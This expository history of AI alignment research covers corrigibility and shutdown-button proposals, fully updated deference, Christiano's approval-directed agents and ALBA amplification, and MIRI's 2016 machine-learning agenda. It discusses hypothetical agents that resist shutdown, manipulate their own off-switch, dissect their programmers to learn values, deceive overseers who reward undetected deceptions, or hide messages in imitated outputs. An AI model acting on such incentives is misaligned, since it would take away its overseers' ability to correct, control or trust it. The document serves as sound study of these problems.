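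The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. Subtracting the second term cancels the score it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press merely for that score. For any first action a₁, the agent's expected score is E[U_N | no press; a₁].

This agent shuts down on command, and it will not give up any utility just to change the chance of a press. But it chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so whether the button works does not affect that choice. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would take slightly more effort. It will not make that effort, because f fully compensates it for any penalty U_S places on runaway machines, however severe.

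The agent may also try to avoid bad news by arranging to be off when the news arrives. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that people would press the button.

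Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from building such arms. The agent's neglect of its shutdown machinery seemed harder to fix. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button won't put any resources into keeping the button working. They couldn't simply tell it to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else either, because it might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoided the neglect, but it made agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

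Soares and his colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five requirements. They had also assumed that somebody could write U_S, the utility function meant to make the agent shut down, which is itself difficult. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machines at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building first could keep parts of the agent running for days. They suggested that researchers might eventually have to abandon utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it.

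### A single disposition to defer

Arbital's *Corrigibility* revised the list of signs, adding that a corrigible agent does not obscure its thinking from its operators. It made repairing a broken shutdown button part of a stronger form of corrigibility, because people might prefer an AI that stays passive to one that actively helps them shut it down.

People can easily imagine one attitude that would produce all the separate behaviours in these lists. A machine with this attitude would understand that it is flawed, perhaps even in how it thinks about its own flaws, and would let its programmers change it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano assumed Yudkowsky had written, is about building such a machine. The agent would see itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished design that may contain mistakes. If it calculated that some drastic action had enormous value,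 it would doubt the calculation and ask them before acting.

The article suggests that this attitude may have a fairly simple core. A full account of human values would include many details peculiar to humans, but aliens building a corrigible AI might need the same principle of deference that humans would. An AI might learn the principle by imagining that it was error-prone and building another AI, then deciding how it would want that AI to behave.

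But the article explains why relying on a trained version of this principle would be "unnerving". Developers can test the AI only while it is less intelligent than people, and it might behave very differently when it reconsiders the principle once it is more intelligent. The article therefore recommends also building in specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI would not want to remove, and using the general attitude as a second line of defence.

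### Learning enough to stop deferring

The most natural way to make an agent humble is to tell it that people know something about its goal that it does not. Arbital calls the obstacle to this approach the "problem of fully updated deference".

Suppose an AI believes that one of three equally likely goals is right and that its programmers know which. Suppose also that it would achieve a value of 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and that people would achieve 7 without it. If it had to act immediately, it could expect only 3.3 from a guess, which is less than 7, so it should let them turn it off. But it would do better to avoid being turned off, study its programmers until it knew the right goal (if it were very advanced, perhaps by taking them apart molecule by molecule), and then achieve the full 10. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist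 shutdown before it has learned anything.

The AI will at least end up with the right goal if the programmers have correctly described how their behaviour reveals it, but if they have made a mistake, it will confidently arrive at a wrong goal and regard their attempts to fix the mistake as interference. Making the goal impossible to learn by observation does not help, because the AI would then have no reason to think that people's choices were a guide to it. One reader objected that shutdown is better than it looks, since people would probably restart an improved version of the AI rather than carry on without it. This makes deference more attractive, but the AI would still have to judge whether to trust the new version.

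Taylor examined the idea behind this argument in 2015 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, before the full version appeared on Arbital around 2017. She considered several models that an AI might have of a person and what each would lead the AI to do. In all of them, the AI assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

| What the AI assumes about the person | What the AI does | Why this is not enough |
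| --- | --- | --- |
| They know their own values and know about the AI | Expects them to communicate their values, for example as a computer program | No real person could write this program |
| They know their own values but not about the AI | Watches them, and may stage moral dilemmas to learn more | It manipulates them, and real people are not perfectly rational |
| They discover their values gradually and know about the AI | Keeps them alive as a source of moral judgments | They would have to specify their moral intuitions exactly |
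| The AI can examine their brain directly | Takes the brain apart and predicts their responses | It no longer needs the person, so its way of learning values must be right from the start |

Taylor also considered a person who leaves hard mathematical questions to the AI, but this person would first have to express all their values in mathematics. None of the models made the AI corrigible, and she concluded that simple uncertainty about the right utility function was not enough to make it so.

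One participant suggested a solution very close to Christiano's position. If developers only wanted corrigible behaviour, they could build agents that learned and respected people's preferences about how the agents behaved. It should not be hard for such an agent to learn that people would rather be listened to than dissected to find out what corrections they would have given. The participant was less sure how to get the same behaviour from an agent that cared only about its users' ultimate values, and thought it might be impossible. Taylor agreed that learning preferences about behaviour was a good way to make agents corrigible, and said she hoped to explore it. Another participant proposed making the AI indifferent to what it would learn. This would not keep the person safe, but the AI would at least have no reason to turn them into a better source of moral information.

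### Deferring because the overseer wants it

Christiano first claimed that his agents would accept correction in his original essay on approval-directed agents, which Arbital preserves. In the essay, Arthur, the agent, does what he expects Hugh, the overseer, to rate highly. The same rule covers changes to Arthur's own design, so Hugh can decide whether Arthur remains approval-directed by approving or disapproving of those changes. Arthur will also look for flaws in his own reasoning if Hugh wants him to.

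Christiano also recommended that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur correctly predicts the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows. This precaution bears on fully updated deference. An agent that aims at people's ultimate values has no reason to consult them when it can predict the result, but Arthur does, because Hugh would rate him badly for not asking.

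About a year later, in his essay on abstract approval-direction, also on Arbital, Christiano applied the idea to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers disassembling its user's brain to learn from it. He wrote that "it doesn't take a genius" to see that the user would not approve. He argued likewise that an agent would shut down if its users rewarded shutting down, even if it believed it could serve them better by staying on.

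Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought an AI should take drastic action if its user would approve on reflection, as the user might if the AI had enough justified confidence and the case was urgent enough. This is reasonable if the AI's confidence is justified. But it also brings back the risk that an AI predicting what its user would approve of on reflection will wrongly conclude that the user would not want to be obeyed now. Christiano preferred to train on answers that people actually give after a few hours or days of thought, which makes this risk smaller than it would be for an AI that imagines centuries of reflection.

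Christiano did not think he had solved the hard problem. Like others, he felt there was an unanswered question about "responsible self-doubt", or how a reasoner can recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed and so act cautiously. An approval-directed agent acts cautiously because its overseer wants caution, so the question then applies to the overseer. He found the question somewhat promising but did not make it a priority.

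### Starting with the wrong theory

Christiano also appealed to deference in answering MIRI's concern about decision theories and priors, which an agent would normally see no reason to change. He argued that an approval-directed agent would consider which prior its overseer wanted future systems to use, instead of passing on its own. An agent that began with a bad prior could therefore help to replace it later. The bad prior might make the agent predict the overseer's wishes less accurately, but the agent would not try to preserve it for its own sake.

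The natural objection is that the agent might do something irreversible before anyone corrects it. Christiano replied in 2016 that people might handle some hazards no better, but he answered more directly in his essay on abstract approval-direction. If the faulty theory governs only how the agent organises its thinking before it chooses an action, the agent still scores the action by the overseer's approval, so a bad action should score badly. The fault would be disastrous only if it caused irreversible trouble while the agent was still thinking about a single action, which Christiano mostly found implausible.

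Christiano offered one possible counterexample, in which someone extorts a single part of an AI. Somebody could run many copies of the part that manages the AI's memory, in situations that reward forgetting. If the original part could not tell whether it was one of the copies, it might let the AI forget a critical fact. Christiano did not take extortion of a whole agent very seriously, and he took this version even less seriously.

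His answer helps much less if the bad prior distorts the agent's prediction of the rating itself, because the agent may then predict an excellent rating for a terrible action.

A bad prior could also cause harm more slowly, by leaving people with weaker AI systems than their rivals have. Taylor addressed this problem in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. She built on Christiano's view that alignment mostly requires AI systems to gain money and other kinds of power for their users as effectively as unaligned systems would for themselves. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, which is why MIRI expected agents to resist shutdown. Their usefulness also means that an AI can seek them for its users without knowing everything the users value.

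The difficulty is that some kinds of power are worth more in some futures than in others. Taylor imagined that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and that people disagree irreconcilably about which. Each solar panel absorbs only one of the colours. If the AI can't find out what its user believes, it can copy the market. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green, it spends 60% of the user's panel budget on those and 40% on panels that absorb blue. A user who accounts for 1% of all spending on panels then gets about 1% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. If the AI bought only green-absorbing panels and the sun turned blue, the user would get no energy.

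Taylor concluded that an aligned AI does not always need a good prior about facts that are hard to check. It can match the prior that a rival AI effectively uses, and so keep up with the rival in every possible future. The same method could cover other settings, such as how much the near future matters compared with the distant future. The method requires an estimate of the rival's prior, and it protects only the user's share of power. It does not protect the user if the rival's prior leads to a disaster that ruins everyone.

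### How much has to go right?

Christiano's fullest statement came in June 2017, in an essay also called *Corrigibility*. He now used the word much more broadly, for an AI that helps people, including by helping them find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it does and keep control of their resources. In his account, an act-based agent turns off when its overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need the "delicately balanced incentives" that utility indifference was meant to provide.

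He agreed with MIRI that deference is fragile if an agent defers only as a means to long-term goals it thinks it shares with people. A slight difference between its goals and theirs could turn it into an adversary. But he still thought that an agent that cares about people's current preferences could accept correction even if it got many details wrong.

Yudkowsky had objected that such judgments seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that one of them was easy in a more objective sense, because judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is simpler than inventing a plan that does. He argued that an agent clever enough to deceive people strategically should therefore be able to tell that they would object, and that a more intelligent agent should make fewer mistakes about this.

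The reply is convincing about what an agent could *know*, but training also has to make the agent act on that knowledge. If overseers reward deceptions they fail to detect, the agent may learn to predict how they will rate a plan after being fooled, rather than what they would think of the plan if they understood it. Christiano set aside the question of whether predictions would stay reliable outside training conditions. He conceded that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of learning.

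MIRI wanted corrigibility largely to protect against such failures. In the 2015 model, U_N can be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, and the agent should shut down anyway. Christiano's agent learns to do its task and to obey the button from the same source, so one fault in its training could spoil both. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism of current methods that train models on feedback from people or other AI systems. These methods combine all norms into a single learned score, with no guarantee that obeying an off-switch will take priority when it conflicts with the task.

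Christiano could answer that MIRI had no working alternative. In 2017 he thought that people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the hard problem, though they could not be sure, and he saw no other credible approach. He and Yudkowsky suspected that corrigibility had a simple core, and Christiano took this as a sign that machines could learn it easily. Yudkowsky later argued that training on human judgments would probably fail to find this core, because deference is an unnatural way for a mind to work.

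Later assessments have favoured parts of both positions. Max Harms, who surveyed the writing on corrigibility in 2024, mostly agreed with Christiano and thought the shutdown-button model had been a distraction, partly because programmers cannot edit a trained network's goals as they would a formula. But he found Yudkowsky's account of a single central disposition encouraging, and doubted that such a disposition would emerge without direct training. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal, such as curing cancer, would give it reasons to resist correction. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that today's language-model agents hardly show such resistance and will let people interrupt them if asked.

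## Would a system stay aligned as it was built up into a stronger one?

An agent that defers to its overseer is limited by that overseer, so Christiano's agents could compete with unaligned ones only if their overseers were more capable than any person. He planned to build these overseers out of the agents, over many rounds. Several readers doubted that the agents would stay aligned throughout, and Christiano shared some of their doubts.

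### The idea in 2014

Christiano's first essay on approval-direction, which is preserved on Arbital, mentioned three ways Arthur, the agent, could help oversee a more powerful successor. He could advise Hugh, the human overseer, on how to define a better overseer, advise Hugh during the rating, or do the overseeing himself. This would work only if the early overseers approved of handing over to more capable ones and could recognise a real improvement.

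Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a companion essay from December 2014, explains the mechanism. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how smart the agents can be.

Developers do not need to build these stages separately. They can define Arthur's rating for an action as the rating Hugh would give if asked, and let Hugh consult Arthur before answering. Arthur's advice is also an action that Hugh can rate, again with Arthur's help. The developers ask Hugh about a random sample of actions and train a model on his answers. Arthur is not much help at first, but as he learns, he and Hugh become a more capable pair, and he learns from the answers they produce.

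In the LessWrong discussion *recent ai safety work*, a reader asked how Arthur would differ from an upload (a copy of Hugh's mind running on a computer). Christiano replied that Arthur only predicts, as well as he can, what Hugh would approve of. With infinite computing power, Arthur would behave like an emulation of Hugh that had unlimited time and could hand questions to copies of itself. Christiano hoped that a realistic system would get as close to this ideal as its abilities allowed.

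The bootstrapping essay does not discuss what happens if Arthur gives bad advice. His advice affects Hugh's ratings, and those ratings train Arthur, so a fault could reinforce itself.

### The ALBA loop

ALBA, Christiano's scheme of 2016, alternates between training, which produces a fast agent weaker than its overseer, and amplification, which combines many copies of that agent into something slower but more capable. If B stands for an overseer and A for a trained agent, the loop runs as follows:

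1. The first overseer, B₀, is a person.
2. B₀ rewards a learner for good behaviour and so trains a fast agent, A₁.
3. Many copies of A₁ work together on each problem for much longer than one copy would take. This group is the next overseer, B₁.
4. B₁ trains A₂, copies of A₂ form B₂, and the loop continues.

Training has to produce an agent that tries to do what its overseer wants, even in situations that didn't come up in training. This requires a solution to informed oversight, since the agent may know things about its actions that the overseer doesn't. Amplification has to produce a group that still tries to do what its members were trying to do. It also has to add more ability than the next round of training loses, or the agents will stop improving. If both steps always preserve alignment, every later agent will be aligned, because the process starts with an aligned person.

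Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on MIRI's shutdown problem, later questioned whether this argument made sense. In a post also titled *ALBA*, he called the proposal good in practice but did not think "aligned" had a meaning separate from an agent's capacity. He imagined a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones people can think up. A much more capable agent could bring about circumstances nobody had thought of, where the reward's success in ordinary life would be little evidence that it still worked.

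Christiano agreed that his whole approach might well break down at this point, although he thought being aligned at a given capacity had at least a superficially plausible meaning. He had argued in October 2016 that an agent could manage with a very basic grasp of human values. It would need to know that people want to avoid anything terrible, stay in control of their machines, and keep up with their competitors. It could learn the rest from them later. In the meantime, it might misjudge what people consider terrible, so it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing some harm.

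### Making a day of review affordable

An amplified overseer might need a day, or 86,400 seconds, to judge a decision that the agent made in one second. Reviewing every decision would therefore take 86,400 times as long as making them. One overseer could keep up with one agent by reviewing one decision in 86,400. Reviewing one in 1,000 would require about 86 overseers per agent, working around the clock.

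The agent therefore has to learn from very few reviews, and it should ask for them where they matter most. Jessica Taylor, who set out Christiano's reasoning in early 2017, gave KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning as a clean but impractical demonstration that this is possible. In its simplest form, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is correct. It answers a new case itself if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer. Otherwise, it asks the overseer, whose reply eliminates at least one hypothesis.

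A learner with 1,000 hypotheses will ask at most 999 questions, however many decisions it makes, and will never give a wrong answer. If each question takes an overseer one day, training takes less than three years of the overseer's time. An agent that makes one decision per second makes more than 31 million a year, so the overseer's time per decision soon becomes small.

KWIK learning from a list of hypotheses is impractical because the list quickly gets too long. If the correct rule depends on 20 unknown yes-or-no settings, there are 1,048,576 hypotheses, and the learner may have to ask almost that many questions in the worst case. A learner that always followed the majority of its remaining hypotheses would make at most 20 mistakes, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, but it would not know when it was making one. The KWIK guarantee also depends on the correct hypothesis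 being on the list. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses may all predict the same wrong answer, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tenth barrel, where nine red balls led the AI to expect another.

Taylor pointed out that oversight requiring little human effort is more powerful than it first appears, because the reviewer can use other AI systems while reviewing a decision. If one reviewer can supervise many agents, those agents can help with the next review.

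### Work that no single member understands

Christiano examined the amplification step in a post of 2 October 2016. In his example, a person and a system together answer a question that the system can't answer alone: whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person asks the system how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

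He wanted to know which abilities this process could never reach, and called such a limit an *obstruction*. In one artificial example, a person's brain contains a random function that turns strings of bits into a single bit. The person hears one bit per second, and asking them is the only way to learn the function's value. If the procedure lasts N seconds, it can never reveal the value for a string of N + 1 bits, however often the developers repeat the amplification. This does not matter if the function is just noise, but if it contains important information for making accurate predictions, a rival that has this information may outcompete the amplified system.

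A harder case was writing a textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, with each copy lasting one day. It may be impossible for anyone to learn general relativity in that time, so the copies have to write a good textbook together although none of them understands the subject. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

Yudkowsky pressed the same point in conversation. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, his full written critique, dates from 2018 but describes earlier, undated conversations. In one of them, he repeatedly asked what a large group of small aligned agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of them knowing the overall picture. They lived only a day because developers could not collect enough training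 examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he does not understand. Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a system could not do. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the rate at which the error's slope changes without calculating it in full. The agents in his example start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent this method without operating a computer that runs a more intelligent AI. He ruled that out because the agents would not understand what the AI was doing, so their good intentions would not influence it.

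This is a serious objection to using amplification to preserve alignment, as well as a puzzle about what the group is able to do. If nobody in the group understands a plan, nobody can recognise that it is harmful. The salt example avoids the problem only because the person understands every step.

Christiano's approach was to look for better amplification procedures and for obstructions at the same time, starting with groups of people working on ideas slightly too complicated for any one of them. In 2016 he thought the problem suited philosophers better than machine-learning researchers. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned amplification into a machine-learning method, which trains a system on hard problems by combining its solutions to easier ones.

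Taylor thought it would remain hard to prove anything about the scheme. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, which she wrote after leaving MIRI, she argued that researchers had no model of agents with limited computing power in which this kind of amplification would work. Even if they had one, they would still need to show that it described humans. Christiano replied that a looser analysis might be enough. He didn't expect a formal proof, but hoped for plausible assumptions about the world with very good evidence for each.

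### How failures multiply

Even if a group can solve hard problems, its members will sometimes fail. If each round of ALBA has a 99% chance of preserving alignment and the rounds are independent, the chance that alignment survives 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To keep that chance at 99%, each round would have to succeed 99.98% of the time. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry about pseudo-genies.

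Christiano described a worse version of this problem in a post of 20 October 2016. A group combines many decisions, and one bad decision may spoil the result. If each decision has a 1% chance of being bad and the group needs ten of them, the result will be bad about 10% of the time. An agent trained to imitate the group starts the next round with that higher failure rate. At this pace, an initial failure rate of one in a million would reach 63% after six rounds.

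His remedy, *reliability amplification*, adapts a standard method for handling occasional computer errors, which is to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. Three copies of the agent discuss a problem, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. If only one copy has gone wrong, the other two may be able to reject its proposal.

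The table shows the best case, in which the copies fail independently and two sound copies always defeat a bad one. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Failure rate of one copy | After a vote among three | After combining ten voted decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 0.73% | 7% |

An agent that starts with a 1% failure rate becomes more reliable with every round, while one that starts at 5% gets worse. Christiano's scheme therefore needs a reliable enough initial agent, but not a perfect one.

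Real copies would fall short of the best case in several ways. If they cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, voting is no better than choosing at random, and the failure rate does not fall. There may also be 99 good answers and one bad one, with no way for the copies that chose different good answers to agree on one. In a long task, each copy may have its own plan, so if one fails, the others cannot continue its plan unless they have all worked out a shared one. A bad copy that is much more intelligent than the others may also persuade them.

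The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so the group becomes more reliable but less able. Amplification has the opposite effect. Christiano needed to combine the two procedures in a way that improved both reliability and ability, which he thought was quite plausible but far from certain. If reliability amplification did not work well, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to any plan for building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

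He thought that approval-directed agents trained by pure reinforcement learning had some protection against their overseer's occasional failures. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, so an agent should still avoid anything the overseer usually rates very badly. Agents that imitate their overseer lack this protection because they copy its failures. But even an approval-directed agent might not learn to maximise its reward precisely enough to avoid occasional bad decisions.

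### Inputs that defeat every copy

Voting helps only if the copies fail on different questions. If a particular question misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong about 65% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Since the copies all come from the same training, they are likely to share weaknesses of this kind.

On 26 October, Christiano proposed a separate remedy called *security amplification*, which aims to make such inputs harder to find. People have weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and an agent trained to imitate people or win their approval will inherit them. His proposed solution, *meta-execution*, breaks the input and the reasoning into small pieces, so that no copy of the agent sees the whole.

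Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of the agent might see only the word "solitaire", while another works with a description of the sentence's structure. An attacker then has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves, instead of just sending the phrase. The copies can make this harder by behaving partly at random.

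Bad arguments are harder, because someone eventually has to evaluate them. Christiano hoped that the copies could check each step abstractly and then ask whether those steps justified the conclusion. An argument might still be wrong but look convincing at every level of checking. He found it hard to construct a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should be called unreasonable.

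Another commenter on LessWrong objected that ALBA depends on how people would respond in a huge number of cases, some of which might be so strange that a person would conclude they were in a simulation and behave unpredictably. Christiano acknowledged that he had not explicitly considered that repeated amplification could make the cases arbitrarily improbable, and that the current version of ALBA could not cope with this. He suggested giving people a button to press when a situation seemed too weird to be real. Developers could then train on such situations more often, so that meeting one would no longer be good evidence of being in a simulation.

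Christiano said that the biggest uncertainty about meta-execution was whether it could work at all, and that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. He later added a note to the post saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### An overseer under pressure

Wei Dai's doubts were mostly about the people in the system. In a LessWrong discussion of ALBA, Christiano said that an AI only needed to want to defer to people's views about philosophy and to have a rough idea of how they would want to handle uncertainty in the meantime. Dai thought it would be very hard to train an AI to do even this. The first agent trained in ALBA is less capable than a person, yet it has to stay aligned when amplified and then help train the next agent. Dai estimated that the share of people who could oversee such training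 was very small and probably zero.

Christiano expected a working scheme to be usable by about as many people as can learn to write a compiler. Most users would rely on professional trainers rather than oversee anything themselves, much as users of Facebook's assistant M relied on the people behind it. Dai objected that users would then be at the mercy of the trainers and their far more powerful machines. Christiano thought this was much like people's existing dependence on software companies, and that the law could deal with it in similar ways.

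Christiano compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than his employer. Such an employee could still refer philosophical questions to the employer. Dai asked how the employee would recognise them, since most people don't realise that they should be uncertain about ethics or decision theory.

He then described an overseer facing an adversary. A trading partner's AI proposes that the two sides merge their AI systems under a new design. It argues that the design is safer and more efficient, and divides control fairly according to each side's current bargaining power. It adds that the overseer's AI is falling behind, so every second of delay weakens the overseer's position. The overseer's AI finds no obvious flaw but can't evaluate some of the arguments. It asks the overseer for guidance, but warns against reading those arguments directly because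 a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate the reader.

Dai argued that the overseer could not safely read the arguments, take time to think or leave the decision to the AI. He added that he had left out ALBA's repeated rounds, which he thought would only make things worse.

Christiano proposed dealing with the time pressure by preparing in advance. If the AI could learn to answer such philosophical questions well enough, people could guide it during training, using invented cases, and it wouldn't have to consult them in a hurry. If it couldn't, he thought any other approach would probably face the same pressure. He had not previously considered that poor philosophy could put an AI at a disadvantage in bargaining, and said he wanted to think about it more. But he still did not think the disadvantage was large, and he regarded better philosophy as a separate problem from controlling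 AI.

The preparation would help with foreseeable questions, but Dai was also worried about new ones that nobody yet recognises as philosophical. Christiano did not see how a philosophical mistake could make the overseer lose control unless an argument gave the overseer a reason to surrender it. He acknowledged that the merger proposal is such an argument, so his answer does not rule out Dai's own example.

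In early 2017, Dai quoted a recent reply to him from Christiano on the *AI Control* blog. Christiano had written that further thought had made him more pessimistic and that he would probably have to step back and think about the situation more broadly. Dai was not sure how much of the approach Christiano meant to reconsider.

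## How much of this did MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda take up?

Some of Christiano's ideas entered MIRI's research plans while these arguments were still going on. On 27 July 2016, MIRI announced a second technical agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Two of its eight research problems came largely from Christiano, and the other six mostly from MIRI's earlier writing.

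### Half of the team

Taylor had described the project on 4 May in a post for MIRI (2016). She, LaVictoire and Critch made up half of MIRI's team and planned to spend most of their time on the project for at least a year. In July, MIRI expected to divide its research time about equally between the new agenda and its 2014 agent foundations programme. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) confirmed the split and named Taylor as leader of the new work. The change may have been smaller in practice. An outside reviewer, who had thought the move a mistake, concluded in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* that most of MIRI's work still appeared to belong to agent foundations.

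Taylor gave the recent success of deep learning as her reason for the project. The 2014 agenda took no position on whether advanced AI would resemble current machine learning, so she proposed studying what would follow if it did. She also expected the subject to make it easier to collaborate with machine-learning researchers.

She thanked Yudkowsky and Christiano for "seeding many of the initial ideas". But she described much of the work as research on task-directed AI, which Yudkowsky called a genie. Seven weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had published on Arbital his list of open problems for such machines and noted that MIRI had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on them. All five problems he described at length reappear in the agenda in some form.

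| Problem | Aim | Main origin | What the agenda cites Christiano's posts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A learner that notices when its training data fit several concepts, and asks which one people meant | 2014 agenda; Yudkowsky's list | One formal set-up |
| Robust human imitation | A learner that reliably imitates people at difficult tasks | Christiano | The argument that imitation is a safe objective |
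| Informed oversight | A learner whose actions an overseer can assess accurately | Christiano | Approval-directed agents, the problem itself and a possible remedy |
| Generalisable environmental goals | A system that pursues goals about the world, not about its sensor readings | 2014 agenda; Yudkowsky's list | Nothing |
| Conservative concepts | A system that makes typical examples of what people ask for | Yudkowsky's list | Nothing |
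| Impact measures | A system that avoids large side effects | 2014 agenda; Yudkowsky's list | Nothing |
| Mild optimisation | A system that stops once it has done a task well enough | Yudkowsky's list; Taylor's earlier work | Nothing |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no incentive to deceive people, resist shutdown or gather resources | 2014 agenda | Nothing |

In their acknowledgments, Taylor and colleagues named only two of the eight problems, imitation and informed oversight, as ones that Christiano had strongly influenced. In its July announcement, MIRI grouped ambiguity identification with these two as work on act-based agents, which suggests that all three belong to Christiano's programme, but ambiguity identification has a different history.

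### Tanks and sunny days

Soares and Fallenstein had included ambiguity identification in the 2014 agenda. They imagined developers who teach an agent human values by labelling many observations of happy people as good. The simplest rule that fits these labels might lead the agent to build mechanical figures that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a learner that could identify ambiguities in its training data and ask its operators about them.

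Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a well-known parable in which the US army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has learned to recognise brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks come from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made.

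One approach is KWIK learning, in which the learner asks a person whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. Taylor and her co-authors cited Christiano for an alternative, in which the learner assigns probabilities directly to combinations of answers. Suppose the learner has to classify a bright picture of an American tank and a dark picture of a Soviet one. It may be unable to predict whether the first answer is "American" or "Soviet", but it can still predict confidently that the two answers will differ, because they differ whether people care about tanks or about brightness, so one reply from a person settles both questions.

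They thought that such a learner might offer useful guarantees if it gave at least some weight to a good set of probabilities. But the full calculation quickly becomes impossible, because even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers. Christiano's contribution was therefore one of several technical options for a problem that MIRI already had.

### Imitation as an objective

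A machine that identifies ambiguities consults a person only in unclear cases. Taylor and colleagues arrived at the idea of imitation by asking what would happen if consulting a person became the machine's whole objective. The machine would then try to do what a trusted human would do given time to think.

They took from Christiano the argument that this objective is safe if the machine optimises it correctly, because the outcome should then be no worse than if the trusted person had possessed the machine's abilities. This guarantee is limited, since a trusted person with superhuman abilities could still make terrible mistakes. It is also difficult to specify what counts as optimising the objective correctly. A machine might operate on the person's brain to find out what they would have done, so a mathematical version of the objective would need to exclude this.

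The practical problem was to find a score that always rises as the imitation gets better. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways of producing one. In *adversarial* training, an imitator answers questions and a second system tries to tell its answers from a person's. The imitator earns a high score by fooling the second system. This easily catches some failures, such as an imitator getting sudoku puzzles wrong when people always solve them, because the second system can check the solutions. But it cannot detect an encrypted message in a picture of a cat, so adversarial training has the same weakness as ordinary oversight.

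*Retrodiction* avoids hidden messages by scoring probabilities instead of finished answers. The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the person's real answer. An imitator that put extra probability on pictures with hidden messages would put too little on the pictures people really make, which would lower its score.

However, a low score is hard to interpret. If a person chooses at random among 1,024 equally good answers, even a perfect imitator gives the chosen one a probability of 1/1,024 and scores −10 (using logarithms to base 2). An imitator that gives a probability of 1/1,024 to an answer the person *always* chooses is very bad, but it also scores −10. Retrodiction may also require far more computation. Taylor and her co-authors noted that variational autoencoders, the most promising models of this kind, can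 imitate people efficiently only by using steps that a computer can run backwards, which they called a fairly strict limitation.

### Approval and its weak point

Taylor and colleagues treated approval-direction as closely related to imitation. They cited Christiano's view that approval might be fairly easy to formalise as an objective without many bad side effects. They also pointed to TAMER, a framework of roughly this kind published in 2009, in which a person rates a learner's actions and the learner pursues that person's short-term approval.

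Taylor and her co-authors focused on an assumption behind the objective, that a more intelligent overseer can adequately judge a simpler learner, and did not attack the objective itself. They used Christiano's example of the plagiarised novel to show why the assumption may be false. In her May post, Taylor had even made Christiano's suggested remedy part of the problem, which she described as training a learner to output both an action and a report on it. By July, she and her co-authors were asking more generally how to train a learner to take actions that people could assess, with the report as one possible method.

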